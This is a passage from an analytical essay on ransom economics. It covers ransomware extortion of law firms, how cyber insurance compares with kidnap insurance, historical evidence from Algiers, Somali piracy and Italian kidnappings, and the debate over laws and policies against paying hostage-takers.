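The records also show how far a firm could move during a negotiation. In one case the gang mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". Later entries rose from $500,000 to $1.5 million, $3.5 million and finally a $6 million "contract". The gang then marked the deal "gold", its label for the final stage. The firm presumably hoped to pay far less than it did when it made its first offer.

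We can't conclude that most law firms pay. Twenty-seven payers out of about 50 organisations would be just over half, but the gang's list began with victims at the "chat" stage, so it probably left out those who never replied. RansomLook's *Leakeddata* recorded 197 posts on the group's leak site by late August 2026. If each post named a different victim who had refused, and only 27 had paid, the payment rate would be about 12%. This calculation is crude, because the posts cover a different period and may repeat some names, but it suggests that these victims may be unusual more for how much they pay than for how often.

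### Why client records are different

Most stolen customer data consists of names, addresses and account details, and criminals already have much of it. Coveware observes that thieves often steal the same customer records more than once in a year. One more copy online does little extra harm, and that harm is spread thinly over many people. The company has to notify them whether or not it pays.

A law firm's files contain things like merger plans, litigation strategy and what clients have told their lawyers in confidence. Outsiders usually haven't seen this material, and it would be very useful to some of them, such as the other side in a lawsuit or takeover. The firm also owes a duty of confidentiality to its clients, who can take their business elsewhere. Researchers cited in OCCRP's *FBI Warns Cyber Extortion Group Is Targeting Law Firms* point out that the damage can spread well beyond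 the firm that was attacked.

Weil told the police and the clients whose documents the thieves had taken, so it was not buying silence towards either. If it did pay, it was presumably trying to keep the documents away from everyone else. A client who learns that a thief briefly had her file is much better off than one whose opponent has read it. Most of the loss from stolen customer data ordinarily comes from the theft itself, but with a client's secrets, most of it may come from publication, which payment might prevent.

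A law firm can therefore distrust the thief and still have a reason to pay. Suppose publication would cost it $60 million in lost clients and legal claims, and payment would again lower the chance of publication from 0.9 to 0.6. Paying up to $18 million would then be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show that a firm could have reason to make payments of the size reported without trusting the gang much. Some secrets, such as a planned takeover bid, also matter very little a year later, so even a few months of silence could be worth buying.

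Jones Day's case fits this explanation. The firm said that an outsider had accessed "a limited number of dated files for 10 clients". Cyber Daily's *Multiple ransomware groups claim hack of legal giant Jones Day* (2026) reports that someone published what looked like a negotiation in which the group demanded $13 million, but that there was no evidence the firm had paid. The group posted the data on 30 March 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Jones Day is latest BigLaw firm to fall victim*. Old files would give a firm less reason to pay, though Jones Day may have had other reasons for refusing.

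Companies other than law firms can also hold secrets like these. The luxury jeweller Graff paid $7.5 million to a Russian gang in 2021, according to *Russian hacking gang extorts luxury jeweler for $7.5 million Bitcoin ransom* (Fletcher, 2022). The gang had first asked for $15 million. JCK reports that Graff refused to negotiate until the breach became front-page news, and that the company said it paid to protect its customers' interests. Graff's records were ordinary customer data, but its customers were rich people who valued their privacy.

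Coveware tells law firms that open communication with clients is the best response to this pressure. That should help a firm that mainly fears its clients will discover a breach it has hidden, but it helps much less when the danger is that an opponent will read the file. Coveware also forecasts that the campaign will reach most of the 100 largest American firms, though it admits it wants the warning to frighten them.

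Law firms also don't always pay with their own money. WilmerHale's insurer, CNA, covered $10 million of the firm's reported payment, according to Antipov. Ventrone told Bloomberg Law that some hackers search a firm's files for its insurance policy and then demand the policy limit. By August 2026, insurers had begun to respond to the losses by raising law firms' renewal prices by 10% to 20%, and at least one had stopped accepting new law firms as clients.

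## Kidnap negotiators and insurers, and how cyber insurance compares

Insurers covered ransoms long before ransomware existed. Kidnap insurance dates from the 1930s, according to *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a comparison of kidnap and cyber insurance by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. About three-quarters of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, use kidnap insurance, according to *Kidnap and ransom insurance*.

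Conversable Economist's blog post *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) explains why such insurance might not work. Kidnappers might seek out insured people and demand far more for them, and if the insurer resisted, its kidnapped customers might never come home. Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, explains in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) and her 2019 book *Kidnap* that insurers avoid these problems by controlling how their customers negotiate and telling each other what they paid.

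### How insurers handle a kidnapping

According to *Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019), employers do not tell their staff about the kidnap insurance policy. A hostage who doesn't know about it can't reveal it to the kidnappers. The policy reimburses the family or firm for the ransom, so they usually have to raise the cash themselves first. This makes it easier to plead poverty, since they may really be short of money during the negotiation.

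The insurer provides a specialist adviser, who first checks that the caller really holds the hostage and that the hostage is alive, because otherwise there is no reason to pay. Negotiators call this check proof of life, and a common method is to ask a question that only the hostage could answer.

Only one person then talks to the kidnappers, ideally a relative or someone from a struggling part of the company. The adviser's hardest job is to stop the family from offering more money whenever the kidnappers threaten violence. Shortland argues that if a threat brings in more money, the kidnappers will make another, worse one. The adviser also arranges the ransom's delivery, since police, thieves or a rival gang might otherwise intercept it.

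About 20 insurance firms, known as syndicates, sell this cover through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace. They compete for customers but follow the same negotiating rules and confidentially share information about past cases. An adviser therefore knows roughly what ransoms kidnappers in an area have accepted before, and which gangs return their hostages.

Sharing information also helps make a kidnapper's promise credible. He has little to lose by cheating a family he deals with only once, but the insurers may meet him again through another customer. In an article for SIOE, a society of institutional economists, Shortland describes this as a "shadow of the future" that rewards honest traders and punishes rogues. As in Shavell and Spier's model, the prospect of further payments gives the kidnapper a reason to keep his word, but here those payments come from other victims.

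The same arrangement reduces the harm that one payment does to later victims. A family that pays too much too quickly passes most of the cost on to strangers, but an insurer with many customers in the area bears some of it. Each syndicate could still save time and fees by settling early and leaving the others to face higher demands. Ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove in court that an adviser had overpaid on purpose. Shortland writes in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) that Lloyd's can instead exclude a syndicate that breaks the rules, and that an outsider would lack the information to price the insurance.

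About 90% of hostages come back alive when the kidnappers have demanded something in return, according to CIR Magazine's *Kidnap* (2020), a notice of Shortland's book. It also cites figures from the security consultancy Control Risks showing that 81% of kidnappings in 2016 lasted less than a week and 4% lasted more than four weeks. In *Good Authority*, Shortland puts the rate of safe return at about 98% for insured victims of criminal gangs, and adds that most kidnappings can be settled for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

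She gives no source for the 98%, and the gap between the two survival rates doesn't measure the effect of insurance. The 90% appears to cover all kidnappings in which demands were made, including those by political groups, while the 98% covers only kidnappings by criminals. Insured hostages also tend to be foreigners or wealthy people, whom criminals have more reason to keep alive.

### Why negotiators shrink their offers

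Conversable Economist quotes a Mexican case from Shortland's 2017 article. Armed men abducted a company owner, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. The insurer's adviser told the family that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000, and that kidnappers there had not yet sent anyone a severed ear. The hostage's brother offered $40,000, said the firm was short of cash, and then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. On the sixteenth day the hostage's wife tearfully pawned her engagement and wedding rings, which brought the total to $99,814. The kidnappers accepted and released the hostage unharmed.

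A kidnapper has no reason to settle while he thinks there is more money to come. In *The Price of a Life*, a chapter of her book, Shortland says the family therefore has to convince him that its funds have run out, using signals that are painful to send. Pawning the rings was one such signal, and the size of each increase in the family's offer is another.

In this invented example, a kidnapper demands $500,000 and spends $1,000 a day guarding and feeding the hostage. The family makes an offer every three days.

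| Day | Offer | Increase | Next increase, if they keep halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | – | – |
| 4 | $60,000 | $20,000 | Too early to tell |
| 7 | $70,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $75,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

On day 7 the kidnapper can expect another $5,000 if he waits three days, and waiting would cost him $3,000, so he waits. On day 10 waiting another three days would bring only $2,500 for the same cost, so he should take the $75,000. Even if he held out indefinitely, the remaining increases would add up to only $5,000.

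Suppose instead that the family had raised its offer by $10,000 each time. On day 10 it would be offering $70,000, which is less than the offer in the table, but the kidnapper would refuse because he would expect another $10,000 in three days and wouldn't know where the increases would stop.

A rich family could make the same offers, so the offers alone don't prove that a family can't pay more. They become more believable with time, because people who could easily pay more are less willing to leave a relative in captivity for weeks. But an experienced kidnapper may know that this is how advisers bargain. In the Mexican case, the ransom came within $200 of the figure the adviser had mentioned at the start. Perhaps the kidnappers believed the family had nothing left, or they also knew the going rate and saw that the offers had reached it.

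### What delay was worth in Algiers

It is hard to test whether delay lowers ransoms, because few people publish the details of modern kidnappings. In *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) used records from 22 Spanish missions to Algiers, which ransomed 4,680 people between 1575 and 1692. Pirates had captured them and sold them into slavery. Catholic religious orders carried the money and bargained with the slave owners, while a crown-appointed notary recorded the details. In 1667, for instance, a mission paid 160 pesos for Juan Antonio Sandier of Valladolid, aged 41, after 15 months in captivity. His family or friends had sent 50 pesos, and alms from the city's cathedral covered the rest.

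The owners could judge a captive's rank from his body and possessions, but they didn't know how much money his family had sent, which the Spanish took care to hide. Surviving instructions told negotiators to delay and to feign indifference to the captives they most wanted. In the bargaining theory that Ambrus and colleagues tested, these tactics work because waiting is harder on a buyer who values the captive highly. An owner who has been refused once therefore concludes that the buyer probably values the captive less, and lowers his price.

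In a simple comparison, ransoms fell by only about 1% for each extra year in captivity. This figure could overstate the effect of delay, because the Spanish may have ransomed less valuable captives later. It could also understate the effect, because captives whose owners overpriced them would have waited longer.

The researchers therefore looked for delays unrelated to a captive's value. News and money travelled slowly, at perhaps 13 kilometres a day overland, so captives tended to wait longer if they came from places far from the negotiators' bases in Madrid and Seville and from the ports the negotiators used. Using only the differences in waiting time that came from this distance, Ambrus and colleagues estimated that an extra year of waiting lowered the ransom by roughly 8%. Being a year older at capture lowered it by only about 1%, so ageing explains little of the drop. The estimate isn't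 precise. In the version covering all captives, which accounts for age, sex and profession, it was 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 9.5%.

This method would fail if families in remote places were also poorer. For 908 captives, the researchers could see how much money came from home, and the amount did not depend on distance. It is also reassuring that distance from Algiers itself, which the owners could have judged more easily, predicted neither the wait nor the price.

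Ambrus and colleagues also fitted a full bargaining model to the records to estimate how the two sides split the gain from each ransom. The gain is the gap between what the captive was worth to the Spanish and the least the owner would have accepted. The Spanish kept 54% of it and the owners 32%, while delay wasted the other 14%.

Another year in Algiers would have cut Sandier's price by only about 13 pesos. The same delay for about a dozen captives like him would have saved enough to ransom one more. That made sense for a religious order trying to free as many people as possible, but much less sense for Sandier.

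The figure of 8% a year is of little use for estimating how much a family today would save by waiting another week. Slave owners in Algiers could put captives to work while they waited, and they generally took care of people they hoped to ransom. A modern kidnapper has to hide and guard his hostage, and may kill him. But the study shows that sellers lowered their prices after a delay, mostly because they took the delay as a sign that the buyer would not pay more.

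### Somali piracy and the case for low ransoms

Paying ransoms in an orderly way saves hostages but also keeps kidnapping profitable. A gang that can count on $100,000 within a few weeks, as long as it doesn't hurt anyone, has a reason to kidnap again.

Shortland replies that the amount matters. In *Held to ransom* she argues that a ransom should leave the kidnappers with no economic profit, meaning they earn no more than they could have by doing something else. Kidnapping then attracts no newcomers. She writes that for many years pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages safely within a week for around $10,000 each. A family that offered much more, hoping for a faster release, would have raised the price for everyone after it.

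Somalia is her main example of what happens when this discipline breaks down. She says a few very large ransoms set off a boom in piracy that only a costly military intervention could stop. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* reports that the average ransom for a ship doubled between 2009 and 2011. Somali pirates collected about $360 million between 2005 and 2012, according to figures that Ambrus and colleagues cite, and by 2011 they were holding captives for eight months on average.

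The timing fits Shortland's account, but it doesn't show that high ransoms caused the boom. The pirates may have demanded more because they had learned they could hold a ship off their own coast for months without anyone stopping them. Captivity also grew longer as ransoms rose, so if shipowners' negotiators were being patient, it did not keep ransoms down. Delay can still lower the ransom within a single negotiation, as it did in Algiers, but it puts little pressure on kidnappers who can easily wait.

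If gangs in the Niger Delta returned hostages for $10,000 for many years, they must also have kept taking them. A ransom that only covers a kidnapper's costs and what he could earn elsewhere will keep newcomers out, but it won't make him stop. Insurers don't need him to stop, because their business depends on some kidnapping. In the passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Shortland explains that kidnappings must be rare for the insurance to be affordable, but that people buy it only if they worry about being kidnapped.

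Payments for protection may also help keep kidnappings rare, alongside low ransoms. Shortland describes how insurers put customers in touch with security consultants, who know which chief, militia or mafia controls an area and arrange for that group to protect the customer. The customer may pay through what looks like an ordinary contract with a taxi company, a guard service or a community project. Some of this money goes to people who would otherwise kidnap the customer's staff, so it is closer to paying extortion in advance than to preventing it. Ransom figures don't include these payments.

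There is also no good comparison group. Shortland contrasts criminal kidnappings with terrorist ones. In terrorist cases, the law stops insurers from helping to pay, governments negotiate instead, and ransoms run into millions of dollars. But terrorists often want publicity or political concessions as well as money. Insurers struggle to sell policies in the worst areas because high prices put customers off, so insured cases come disproportionately from places where kidnapping is already under control.

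Shortland's argument is convincing as advice to someone who will pay anyway. A small, slow payment rewards kidnappers less than a large, fast one, and the Algiers records suggest that buyers can get those terms. Her evidence does not show that there would be more kidnappings if nobody paid.

### Who decides when a company has cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have much less control than kidnap insurers over what their customers do. The fullest account is *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a RUSI study based on a year of interviews and workshops with insurers, brokers, lawyers, incident responders and officials. Almost all the interviewees said that insurers do not tell victims whether to pay.

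The best-known counterexample is Lake City, Florida, which paid a ransom in 2019. A city spokesperson told ProPublica that "our insurance company made the decision for us". Someone directly involved in the case told MacColl and colleagues that the spokesperson was mistaken. This person said that the advice came from an outside lawyer, and that the spokesperson lost track of who was who because so many people were on the call. The source is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they had a reason to protect the insurer.

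Insurers have some say over the payment itself. Many policies reimburse a payment only if the insurer consented in writing beforehand, though a company needs no consent to refuse to pay. Insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they approve payments only as a "last resort", but few policies spell out what a company must try first. An American broker had never seen an insurer overrule a company that had decided to pay, except mainly in cases where the payment might break sanctions.

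Some insurers withhold consent to a ransom payment until the negotiators have brought the price down. The ransomware gang LockBit complained about this in its ransom note, telling victims that "sneaky" insurers never pay the maximum in the contract and disrupt negotiations. The complaint suggests that such insurers were costing LockBit money, though the gang may also have hoped to turn victims against them.

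Insurers also keep panels of approved lawyers, investigators and negotiators whom a customer can call after an attack. A handful of firms on these panels have dealt with thousands of cases between them and know which gangs supply working decryption keys, so they can tell a victim how far to trust a particular attacker. This knowledge is the closest equivalent in cyber insurance to the information that kidnap insurers share.

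But the panel firms have no common rules for negotiating, and MacColl and colleagues heard that their quality varies a lot. At least one firm reportedly charges a flat fee for negotiating plus a percentage of every payment it handles, so it earns more if the victim pays, and more still if the ransom is large. Lawyers often coordinate the response, and one insurance executive said these lawyers use the fear of lawsuits and regulators very effectively.

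To limit the insurer's losses, policies usually run for a year and often cap ransom cover below the policy's overall limit. After heavy losses from ransomware, insurers also raised their prices and set stricter requirements for new customers. Many now require multifactor authentication, which means users need a second proof of identity besides a password. Kidnap insurers can impose comparable conditions, and The Economist mentions private guards and staff curfews. But RUSI found that cyber insurers had struggled to agree on minimum security standards, and that competition for customers had kept them from putting the common good ahead of their own interests.

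RUSI brought together 25 specialists from both kinds of insurance, who agreed that the kidnap rules couldn't simply be copied. A family can hide its savings from a kidnapper, but a hacker may have read the company's accounts and insurance policy before making his first demand, which makes shrinking offers less convincing. The hacker also has no hostage to guard, so he can wait at little expense while the company loses money every day. And a kidnapper gives up his leverage when he releases a hostage, but a gang that sells silence can keep a copy of the data.

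Quick payment also suited the insurers at first. Shortland says in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* that insurers paid small ransoms without question to keep their customers in business, and that ransoms then "kept growing and growing".

Delay can still help ransomware victims, but here it helps by giving them time to find out what they can restore and whether a free decryption key exists. A specialist who had managed hundreds of negotiations told MacColl and colleagues that victims become less likely to pay if they can put off the decision by even a few days. Insurance that covers lost business makes the wait more affordable, especially for a small company that could not otherwise hire experts.

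### Whether insured victims pay more often

MacColl and colleagues concluded that there was "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay, but this doesn't show that insurance makes no difference. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews, and many interviewees worked for insurers or firms that insurers hire. Several policymakers and police officers told them that insurance was encouraging payments.

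Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues also found that people disagreed about this in *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (2023). They reconcile the two views with a model that accounts for details of the attack, such as how badly it interrupts business and whether the attacker has stolen sensitive data.

A version of the payment condition shows how insurance could push a victim either way. Suppose the insurer reimburses a share s of the ransom and a share t of the loss that follows a refusal. If we ignore the other costs of paying, the company comes out ahead by paying when

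(1 − s) × R < (1 − t) × (p1 − p0) × L

When s and t are equal, they cancel out and insurance doesn't change the company's calculation. The insurer has its own calculation: if the company pays, the insurer pays s × R and saves t × (p1 − p0) × L. The table applies both calculations to the invented company from the first section, which had locked systems and no backups and could sensibly pay up to $2.4 million without insurance.

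| Ransom reimbursed | Loss reimbursed | Company's ceiling | Insurer's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $2.4m | $2.4m |
| 80% | 50% | $6m | $1.5m |
| 50% | 80% | $0.96m | $3.84m |

If the policy covers ransoms better than losses, the company will want to pay ransoms that the insurer ought to refuse. At $3 million, for instance, the company would gain by paying and the insurer would lose. A policy that covers losses better has the opposite effect, because the company can afford to hold out at the insurer's expense. One broker told MacColl and colleagues that a client's refusal to pay can often cost the insurer a lot more money.

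Data theft tends to push the company towards paying. An insurer can pay for lawyers and notices to customers, but it can't do much about embarrassment or lost clients, so t is low for that part of the harm. Several interviewees from insurers and incident-response firms said that data theft made it harder to persuade clients to treat payment as a last resort.

MacColl and colleagues found evidence that once gangs are inside a network, they look for the victim's insurance policy and use it to set a higher demand. There is weaker evidence that gangs choose victims because they are insured, which could increase the number of attacks. A member of the gang REvil told an interviewer in 2021 that insured companies were "one of the tastiest morsels", but the researchers found that most gangs break in wherever they can. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks typically advertise the victim's country,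 industry and revenue, and do not usually mention insurance.

### What insurers' claims show

In the latest claims data, most insured victims refused to pay. Coalition (2026), an American insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reported that a record 86% of businesses refused in 2025. The other 14% paid, compared with 44% in 2024, according to MSSP Alert (2026). The fall may be smaller than it looks because the two figures may not cover the same group. MSSP Alert describes the 2024 figure as the share who paid when the demand was "reasonable and necessary".

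Coalition's British customers paid no ransoms in 2025, according to Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware*, which doesn't report how many of them were attacked.

The 14% is also lower than Coveware's rate of 23% for the third quarter of 2025. Coalition offers its customers security tools as well as insurance, and it credits backups and response plans for the refusals. Its customers may be better prepared than most companies. But a rate this low would be hard to explain if insurance alone made victims willing to pay.

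Insurers also say they reduce the size of payments. Coalition's negotiators cut ransoms by an average of 65% in 2025, according to the insurer's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). In the insured claims collected for NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* (2026), the average demand on smaller companies between 2020 and 2024 was about $3 million, and the average payment was about $1.2 million, or 60% less. The two NetDiligence averages may cover different victims, because the average demand may include companies that refused to pay.

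A discount is a poor measure of success, because attackers choose the starting figure and can raise it if they expect hard bargaining. *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts the average demand on Coalition's customers at more than $1 million in 2025, up 47% from the year before. A 65% discount on $1 million leaves $350,000 to pay, while the same discount on the previous year's average of about $680,000 would have left $238,000.

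The amount paid is more informative. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that the average ransom payment by customers of Cowbell, another American cyber insurer, fell by roughly 44% between 2022 and 2025, even though attacks rose by 45% in 2025. Cowbell attributes the fall to better negotiation, better claims handling and better-prepared customers. But Chainalysis found that the median payment it could trace rose more than fourfold in 2025. The two companies count different victims, and Cowbell's average could also have fallen because its customers became smaller on average or it lost a few large payers.

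None of these insurers compares its customers with similar companies that have no insurance. The Dutch case files allow that comparison, and in them insurance was associated with larger payments but not clearly with more frequent ones. Some attackers may have found the policy and raised their demand to match it, and some victims may have bargained less hard because the insurer was paying. Insured companies may also have had more valuable data, in which case they would have paid more even without a policy.

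## Laws and policies against paying kidnappers

Kidnap insurers accept that families will pay and try to keep ransoms low, but some governments have tried to stop the payments altogether. Italy froze the assets of hostages' families, and Colombia briefly made it a crime to pay. The United States and Britain have no-concessions policies, which are public commitments not to pay or reward hostage-takers.

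### Italy's freeze on family assets

From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, criminals in Italy kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom. *Ransom kidnapping* (Montalbano, 2016) attributes the abductions to Sardinian bandits, the Sicilian Mafia and the 'Ndrangheta, a Calabrian mafia that turned kidnapping into an industry. These groups took far more victims than the political kidnappers of the same period, although historians have written much more about the political cases.

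In January 1991, the Italian government's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991) required prosecutors handling a kidnapping for ransom to request a freeze on the assets of the hostage, the hostage's spouse and any relatives or in-laws living with them. It also required judges to grant the request. The authorities could already freeze a family's assets, but had previously decided case by case. The decree also restricted kidnap insurance.

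The freeze blocked the family's access to its money, which was meant to show kidnappers that there was nothing to collect. The family still had as much reason to pay a ransom as before.

Some families got around it by not reporting the kidnapping or by getting friends to raise the ransom, according to a practitioner's account cited in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012). Kidnappers could also finish before the police heard about the crime. In an "express" kidnapping, they might force the victim to withdraw as much as a cash machine allowed, then release the victim within hours.

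Detotto and colleagues studied 134 hostages who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. The hostages were held for an average of 57 days, and three-quarters of the cases involved a ransom. In their model, a kidnapper decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or wait for a better one. While he waits, the police may find him, or the hostage may escape or die. If a freeze on the family's assets makes later offers grow more slowly, he should settle sooner. But if the freeze forces the family to collect money secretly from friends, the case could take longer.

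After the 1991 law, Sardinian kidnappings were either very short or very long, with the long ones lasting about 200 days on average. In the basic model, the law had no clear effect on duration. When the model allowed for a general trend towards longer captivity, hostages taken after the law were about three times as likely to leave captivity on any given day as those taken before it.

That second result rests on only about 17 hostages taken after the law, and it appears only when the model includes the trend. The researchers also report that the law made express kidnappings more common, but their estimate is almost no evidence of this, because the effect is practically zero and its standard error is about 70 times as large.

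### Why kidnapping declined in Italy

The timing makes the law look successful. The Sardinian data include about 47 surviving hostages from the 1970s, 38 from the 1980s, 16 from the 1990s and three from the 2000s. In *Ransom Kidnapping*, Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019) say without qualification that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings. They add that it may also affect how long hostages are held and how many die.

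Their 2012 study can't establish the first part of that claim, because it examines how long kidnappings lasted, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure what made criminals decide to kidnap. The number of Sardinian hostages had already fallen by about a fifth before the decade in which the law took effect. The law also gave families a reason to hide kidnappings, so some of the later drop may be due to underreporting.

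The effect of policing is just as hard to isolate. Detotto and colleagues measured policing by the share of the previous five kidnappings that had led to an arrest and conviction, which averaged only 6%. That share had no clear effect on how long hostages were held. But people who expect to be caught may not kidnap anyone in the first place, and a study of how long captivity lasts would not detect that.

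The 'Ndrangheta also built up a large cocaine business during these years, and a gang with a more profitable trade has less reason to guard hostages in the mountains. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that hostage deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, and less common after it later increased the penalty for murder. The likely reason is that a kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence risks little more by killing the hostage, who is a witness.

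The strongest sceptic of these laws is Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), he writes that outlawing ransoms in Italy and Colombia had "little apparent effect". He thinks kidnapping declines when the authorities catch kidnappers and break up their gangs. His claim is too strong for Italy, where kidnapping fell sharply. Italy's asset freeze may well have contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

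A bill in the Italian Senate would have loosened the rule by once again letting prosecutors and judges decide whether to freeze a family's assets, provided they gave reasons.

### Colombia's ban on paying

Colombia's Law 40 of 1993 tried to make paying a ransom a crime, but the Constitutional Court struck down its central provisions later that year in decision C-542. The court reasoned that a family paying to save a hostage acts out of necessity, defending the constitutional rights to life and liberty when the state has failed to. It concluded that the state could not punish a family for refusing to sacrifice a relative to the public's interest in discouraging future kidnappings.

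This objection applies even if a ban deters kidnappers, so good evidence of deterrence might not have satisfied the court. The ban would still have protected strangers by requiring a family to give up someone it could save. Italy's freeze has a similar effect on the hostage, but it mostly avoids prosecuting the family.

Colombia later had some of the world's highest kidnapping rates, with more than 2,000 victims in some years. This is little evidence for or against bans, since the court struck Colombia's down before anyone could learn much from it. Jenkins also objects that a ban might drive negotiations underground and would be hard to enforce against families whom most people pity.

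### Refusing to make concessions to terrorists

The American no-concessions policy grew out of a few crises. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the US ambassador, and Brazil released 15 prisoners to get him back. Guerrillas there then kidnapped other diplomats and raised their demands. Brazil released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. At first the United States was content to let host governments make such deals, because it held them responsible for protecting diplomats.

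In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. When a journalist asked President Richard Nixon about this demand, he said the government would not give in. The group killed both Americans and a Belgian official hours later. According to Jenkins, Nixon's answer about this case then became general policy.

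*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) offers the best evidence that a policy against paying kidnappers works. It compares kidnappings of people from three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten "concessionaire" countries that reportedly pay. The last two groups overlap heavily because most of the concessionaires are also in the EU. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which someone made a concession.

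| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten concessionaire countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimates when that rate changed. They concluded that terrorists' earlier success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

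Kidnappings of Americans still rose, but Brandt and colleagues argue from these estimates that the increase would have been much larger if the United States had made more concessions.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the American think tank New America, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about deterrence. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. It used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

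They did find a large difference in what happened to hostages after their capture. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the EU (excluding Britain), 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Captors of all kinds murdered 41 of the 225 Americans, or about 18%, compared with about 5% of the other Westerners.

Hostility towards the United States could explain part of this difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Jenkins points out that jihadists often wanted revenge. He also cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, published at West Point, which observes that jihadists were hostile to France too but released French hostages much more often than American ones. The most useful comparison is between hostages held by the same group in the same place. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held, while none of the four Americans survived.

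Even in those cases, a willingness to pay might not have been enough. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, says that ISIS reportedly demanded €100 million for the American journalist James Foley and did not seem very interested in getting the money.

New America's evidence from France is weaker. Twelve of the 16 French deaths on its list came after a failed rescue in 2010, when President Nicolas Sarkozy promised to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. But at least five of those 12 died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for attempted or threatened raids, so the figures mix the effects of refusing to pay and using force.

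### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Brandt and colleagues asked whether concessions led to more kidnappings than there would otherwise have been. New America compared the total number of hostages from each country, which depends heavily on how many of its citizens work or travel in dangerous places.

Suppose a country that refuses to pay has 10,000 citizens in such places and 20 are kidnapped each year, while a country that pays has 2,000 there and ten are kidnapped. The first country has twice as many hostages, but each citizen of the second is two and a half times as likely to be kidnapped. New America's totals can't rule out a difference like this, because they don't include the number of people at risk.

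Kidnappers also often take whoever is available. They may not know a victim's nationality until afterwards, and criminal gangs sometimes sell their hostages to terrorists. Loertscher and Milton concluded that nationality affected what happened to hostages but did not appear to affect who was taken.

If that is right, comparing countries could miss the harm that ransoms do. Suppose France pays a large ransom and the kidnappers respond by seizing more Westerners of every nationality. Kidnappings of Americans and French citizens would both rise, and a comparison of the two would make the ransom look harmless. Loertscher and Milton accept that ransoms might encourage groups to kidnap more people overall, though their data gave little support to the idea that groups target particular countries.

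Opportunity may also explain the increases in kidnapping that Brandt and colleagues found, which they dated to after 2006 for the EU and after 2008 for the concessionaires. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda kidnapped some of its victims in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. If al-Qaeda expanded there at about the same time, kidnappings of Europeans would have risen even without government ransom payments.

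The numbers are also small enough that a few events can change the results. In a database of terrorist incidents, Jenkins counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year. In Loertscher and Milton's data, Turkey ranked high partly because two incidents produced 77 hostages. Those incidents count for much more in a study that counts people than in one that counts kidnappings.

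Secret payments make all the results less reliable. The journalist Peter Theo Curtis spent 22 months as a hostage of al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria before Qatar negotiated his release in 2014. His family and the American and Qatari governments denied that anyone had paid, but Qatar had reportedly helped arrange ransoms for European hostages. A researcher who misclassifies such a case will misjudge how often a country's citizens are ransomed and what happens afterwards.

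Jenkins, who discloses that he has been involved in private ransom payments, sides mainly with New America on who gets kidnapped. RAND's researchers had reached a similar view in the 1970s. But he thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them prevents it. In Argentina, for example, the government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands to tens of millions of dollars.

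The evidence suggests that paying generously where the police are weak probably leads to more kidnappings. It is much less certain that one government can protect its own citizens by refusing to pay while other governments, companies and families still do.

### What changed for American families in 2015

The American policy against paying ransoms applied to the government, and officials had long tolerated private payments. But when ISIS was holding Americans in Syria, officials warned at least two families that they could be prosecuted for trying to pay, because American law forbids material support for terrorist organisations.

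In June 2015, after a policy review, President Barack Obama announced that the government would still make no concessions but would not prosecute families who paid. Many journalists reported this as a reversal, but Jenkins says it confirmed existing practice, since the Justice Department said it had never considered prosecuting families. Families who had been warned of prosecution could not have known that, so the announcement removed an obstacle to paying.

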